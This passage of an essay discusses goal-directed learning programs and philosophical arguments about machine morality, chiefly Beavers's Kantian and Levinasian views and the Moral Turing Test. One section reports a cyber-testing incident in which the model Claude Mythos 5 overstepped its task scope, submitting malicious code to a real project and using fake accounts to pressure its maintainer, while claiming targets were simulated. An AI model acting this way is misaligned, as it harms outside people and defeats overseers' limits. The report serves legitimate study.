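Over ten runs, the program averaged 93.3 per cent accuracy on irises, 92.6 on wines and 94.7 on breast cancer diagnoses, but only 55.9 on handwritten digits. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 91.1 per cent on irises, a difference of one flower in the test set of 45. When the program could not change the rules, its accuracy on irises fell to 66.7 per cent.

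The evidence for the energy mechanism is much weaker. Removing the energy cost from the program's decisions lowered accuracy to 91.1 per cent, again a difference of one flower and well within the variation between runs. Another version scored 86.7 per cent, but ter Horst and Zambrano describe it in one place as having every constraint active and in another as lacking the energy coupling.

The budget is also too large for the program to be at risk of running out. Training on irises takes 2,100 predictions, with 105 flowers shown 20 times each. A program that guessed at random among the three species would get about 700 right and 1,400 wrong, for a net loss of 7,000 units. Changes to the rules could use at most 240 more, because the program is limited to 30 rules. It would finish with over 2,700 units without learning anything. Ter Horst and Zambrano say they set the starting energy high enough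 not to interfere.

Beavers and Harrison emphasize that their program stops changing its rules without an instruction to stop, typically around step 450. But their settings prevent any change after step 500 or after 20 changes, and their own definition of teleodynamic learning excludes such outside limits. They report that the limits rarely took effect, but they have not proved that the program would always stop without them.

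The Distinction Engine manages an energy budget that its designers set, but it does not maintain itself. Its energy is a number in memory, and predicting iris species correctly does nothing to keep the computer running. If someone scrambled the species labels, its predictions would be no better than guesses, but by the same arithmetic its rules would still survive training. Even after "system death", the program would be intact and able to process another flower.

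## From goal-directed behaviour to machine morality

A machine with goals of its own might still lie or steal to reach them. No public source shows that Beavers and Harrison's chapter discusses this problem, so the link between goals and ethics below is an inference from Beavers's other writings.

Some ideas attributed above to Beavers and Harrison also belong to other people. Deacon and Koutroufinis compared the frog with the soup and put computers on the same level as clocks. Kolchinsky and Wolpert came up with the examples of the food-hiding birds and the agent in a row of five places, and they defended viability as a measure. Ter Horst and Zambrano claimed that the Distinction Engine stops by itself.

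### From "thinking" to "morality"

Beavers's main text on machine morality is *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, a chapter in the 2011 collection *Robot Ethics*. It starts with Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested that the prediction came true, although no machine had yet passed Turing's test by holding a conversation as a human would. In Beavers's view, the meaning of "thinking" had changed. Once researchers treated thinking as computation, computers could do it too, but the word no longer had much to do with thoughtfulness, insight or wisdom; he granted that his phone was smart, for example, but did not consider it wise.

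Beavers expected engineers to change "morality" in the same way. According to an AI-generated abstract of the chapter, he began with the difficulty of building a machine that follows either of two major ethical theories. Kant's theory requires an agent to act only on principles that everyone could follow, while utilitarianism requires it to choose whatever produces the most happiness overall. Both face what Beavers called the moral frame problem.

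The original frame problem, from artificial intelligence research in the 1960s, was how a program could work out what an action leaves unchanged without checking every stored fact. Philosophers broadened it into the problem of telling what is relevant without first examining everything. The moral version concerns which facts bear on a moral decision. Suppose a utilitarian robot has ten options at each decision, and each option has ten possible results. Six decisions in a row then give a trillion possible courses of events, and the robot needs some sense of what matters before it can ignore any of them.

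A Kantian robot has less to predict, but it has to describe what it is going to do. "I will lie whenever it suits me" fails Kant's test, because nobody would believe anyone if everyone did it. "I will lie to a murderer about where his victim is" seems to many people to pass, though Kant condemned that lie. The test does not specify which description the robot should use. In *Autonomous Reboot*, the philosopher Jeffrey White recalls a similar worry from Laszlo Versenyi, who wrote in 1974 that a perfectly safe moral robot would need "almost infinite knowledge" of what is good or bad for people.

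Designers mix several theories or try to give machines something like virtues, and they judge the result by what the machine does. Interest in virtues has continued, and Stenseke (2025) proposes a virtue-based framework in *How to build nice robots*. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a Moral Turing Test for judging results. A judge questions a human and a machine about moral matters, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

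A machine that passed would count as moral whatever went on inside it. Conscience, intention and the rest of what Beavers calls interiority would then be sufficient for moral agency but not necessary. He thought this would erase the philosopher James Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent picks out the morally relevant facts and applies principles to them. A full ethical agent also has the autonomy that people usually think makes someone answerable for an action.

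Without that distinction, Beavers argued, only causal responsibility remains. A worn brake pad can cause a crash, but nobody expects it to feel guilty. If a drunk driver is responsible only in the sense that the brake pad is, then guilt and blame don't apply to him either. Beavers called this outcome ethical nihilism. According to White, he considered avoiding it the "hard problem" of machine ethics, and proposed rearranging traditional moral concepts until they could guide engineers.

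The comparison with "thinking" gives Beavers less support than he needs. He could call his phone smart and still know what wisdom was, so people could presumably call a machine moral and still know what a conscience was. What engineers find convenient also doesn't determine whether moral agency requires interiority. His worry is more plausible as a prediction about habits. Courts and employers that got used to judging machines by results might gradually stop asking what people intended. Even if they did, that would not show that intentions had never mattered.

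### Good conduct without a conscience

A patient who gets medicine from a robot mainly wants the right dose, and would be worse off with a kind nurse who gave the wrong one. Thomas Powers defends this attitude, which he calls "limited behaviorism", and White quotes his view that right acts are equivalent whether a machine or a human performs them. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan weigh the arguments for and against developing artificial moral agents and find strong reasons to continue, provided that people do so responsibly.

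This is hard to fault from the patient's side, except that the patient needs the robot to be reliable, and a record of good behaviour may not show that it is. White imagines a robot that stops its housework to rescue a neighbour's cat from a fire. The rescue seems admirable unless the robot started the fire to look like a hero. So even someone who cares only about conduct has a reason to ask what produces it.

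The Moral Turing Test is a poor guide to machine morality. Humans often act immorally, so a machine could match them and still behave badly. Also, a conversational test measures a machine's statements about right and wrong, which may differ from its behaviour.

A recent case shows how large that difference can be. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into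 accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, so it may not have been considering the harm when it acted. Either way, the correct judgement it gave when asked did not govern its conduct, so an examiner who had only asked questions would have found no problem.

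In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) raises a different objection to building ethics into machines. He argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not for just anyone in the same situation. Suppose a woman has to decide whether to give up her career to nurse her father. A program could recommend an answer, but it could not settle the question for her as a calculator settles a sum, because she has to stand by the decision. This seems right about her dilemma but has little bearing on the dose of medicine.

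### A robot that can do wrong

In *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, Beavers asked what a robot would need to be a genuine moral agent by Kant's standards. A related abstract on PhilPeople divides the beings in Kant's ethics into five kinds, only one of which is a true moral agent. Animals act solely from inclination, while a divine intellect acts solely from reason and so always does its duty.

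Neither of them experiences an "ought". A dog that steals a sausage has no idea of a duty to leave it alone, while a divine intellect has no wish to steal. But someone who finds a full wallet may want to keep it and also recognise a duty to return it. Only for a being like this, who could do wrong, does the moral law take the form of a command. Beavers's argument then runs as follows:

1. Nobody can hold an agent morally accountable unless it is subject to an "ought".
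2. An agent is subject to an "ought" only if it could act immorally.
3. So anyone who builds a genuine moral robot must build in the possibility of immoral behaviour.
4. We cannot morally want that, so we should want robots that only simulate moral behaviour.

By this standard, having goals of its own would not be enough to make a machine subject to an "ought" in Kant's sense, just as it is not enough for the dog. Having several goals would not change this, since a dog can hesitate between its food and its owner's call without regarding either as a duty. Harmful behaviour is not enough either, so the fact that Mythos 5 did things it should not have done does not show that it was subject to such an "ought".

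Beavers then turned the argument against Kant, asking why, if we would rather have robots that simulate morality than robots that can choose evil, we should want anything different for human beings. He concluded that Kant had assumed humans are fallen, and so had let religious doctrine into a theory he meant to derive from reason alone.

A Kantian could reply that people already have wills, which would be overridden by making them incapable of wrongdoing, whereas a designer who builds a robot without a will overrides nothing. This answers Beavers for people alive now, but it works less well for future children, who, like the robot, have no wills to override. A Kantian would need another reason to want those children to be free.

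Ryan Tonkens made a separate case against Kantian robots in 2009. As White explains it, Tonkens thought that people who built such robots would be treating them merely as means to human ends, which Kant forbids, and that a robot that understood this would find its own existence morally abhorrent. White answers with Versenyi, who held that it makes no difference whether a moral agent has a human body or a mechanical one, and even that people who could create moral robots would wrong themselves by not doing so.

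Others doubt that the question will arise. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Kantian machines are not feasible. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, agree that robots could not meet Kant's standards and suggest that it is permissible to prevent robots from becoming moral agents, out of respect for human life and its rational nature.

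The fourth step of Beavers's argument is the weakest. It is persuasive if the alternative to a free robot is one that always behaves well, but nobody can build such a robot if Versenyi is right about how much it would have to know. A robot that cannot be tempted could still do serious harm out of ignorance or because its designers made a mistake. The choice would then be between two kinds of fallible machine, and Kant's theory does not determine which is safer.

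### From having a goal to having a duty

A theory of goals could still explain why an outcome matters to the machine at all, which a list of moral rules does not. According to *On the naturalisation of teleology*, an outcome matters because the system itself gains or loses by it.

An agent can benefit from its own activity, or pursue a goal with some skill, without acting rightly. A tapeworm benefits at its host's expense, and a burglar who finds the front door locked may try a window. Even a good goal may not create an obligation. A man who cooks for his elderly neighbour because he enjoys it can stop when he gets bored, unless he has promised to do it. So a theory of machine morality would need a standard for judging goals and a reason to act rightly when one would rather not. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, lists "a teleology toward the good" among the conditions for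 a machine to be a moral agent, along with a body, adaptive learning and empathy. An account of goals might explain the teleology, but it would not explain what makes the end good.

Beavers's early work on Levinas offers one source for the missing obligation. His lecture *Introducing Levinas to undergraduate philosophers* presents the view that the "ought" arises in contact with another person, before any reasoning. At first, the self enjoys the world, eating bread or listening to Beethoven, and makes what it enjoys part of itself. Then it meets another person, whom it cannot consume in this way, and feels that person as a weight against it.

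Beavers gave his audience the example of someone in the street ahead pushing over a garbage can. You may or may not pick it up, but you don't feel that the can has suffered an injustice. If he pushes a person into the street instead, and that person looks up at you from the ground, you feel a need to respond, and for Levinas that is already the moral command.

The self that enjoys the world resembles Deacon's self-maintaining systems, which take in material and use it to keep themselves going. Beavers does not make this comparison, but it suggests that a machine with goals would still lack a concern for other people's needs that holds even when those needs interfere with its own upkeep.

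Beavers admitted that he could give no rational argument for something that happens before reason, and that Levinas can only appeal to us. One difficulty is that people who feel nothing when they see the person on the ground still ought to help, so the obligation can't consist only in the feeling. Machines make the difficulty worse. A designer could train a robot to stop for people and ignore garbage cans, and its behaviour would not reveal whether it felt any demand, a question the Moral Turing Test also leaves open.

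In a later project, Beavers looks to commands as the source of obligation instead. The Center for Philosophy of Science describes his plan to explore a "Machine Command Theory of Ethics", partly analogous to divine command theory, which might prove morally necessary as automation increases. In divine command theory, an act is obligatory because God commands it. In the machine version, either people might take God's place and command machines, or machines might command people, as when a car refuses to start for a drunk driver. The name fits the second reading a little better.

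Both readings face a problem that Plato raised about the gods in the *Euthyphro*. If an act is right only because someone commands it, then a command to do something cruel would make cruelty right. If the commander chooses the act because it is already right, the standard of rightness comes from something other than the command. Believers can reply that God is perfectly good and would never command cruelty. Neither engineers nor their machines can use that reply, so a machine command theory would need an independent way to tell which commands deserve obedience.
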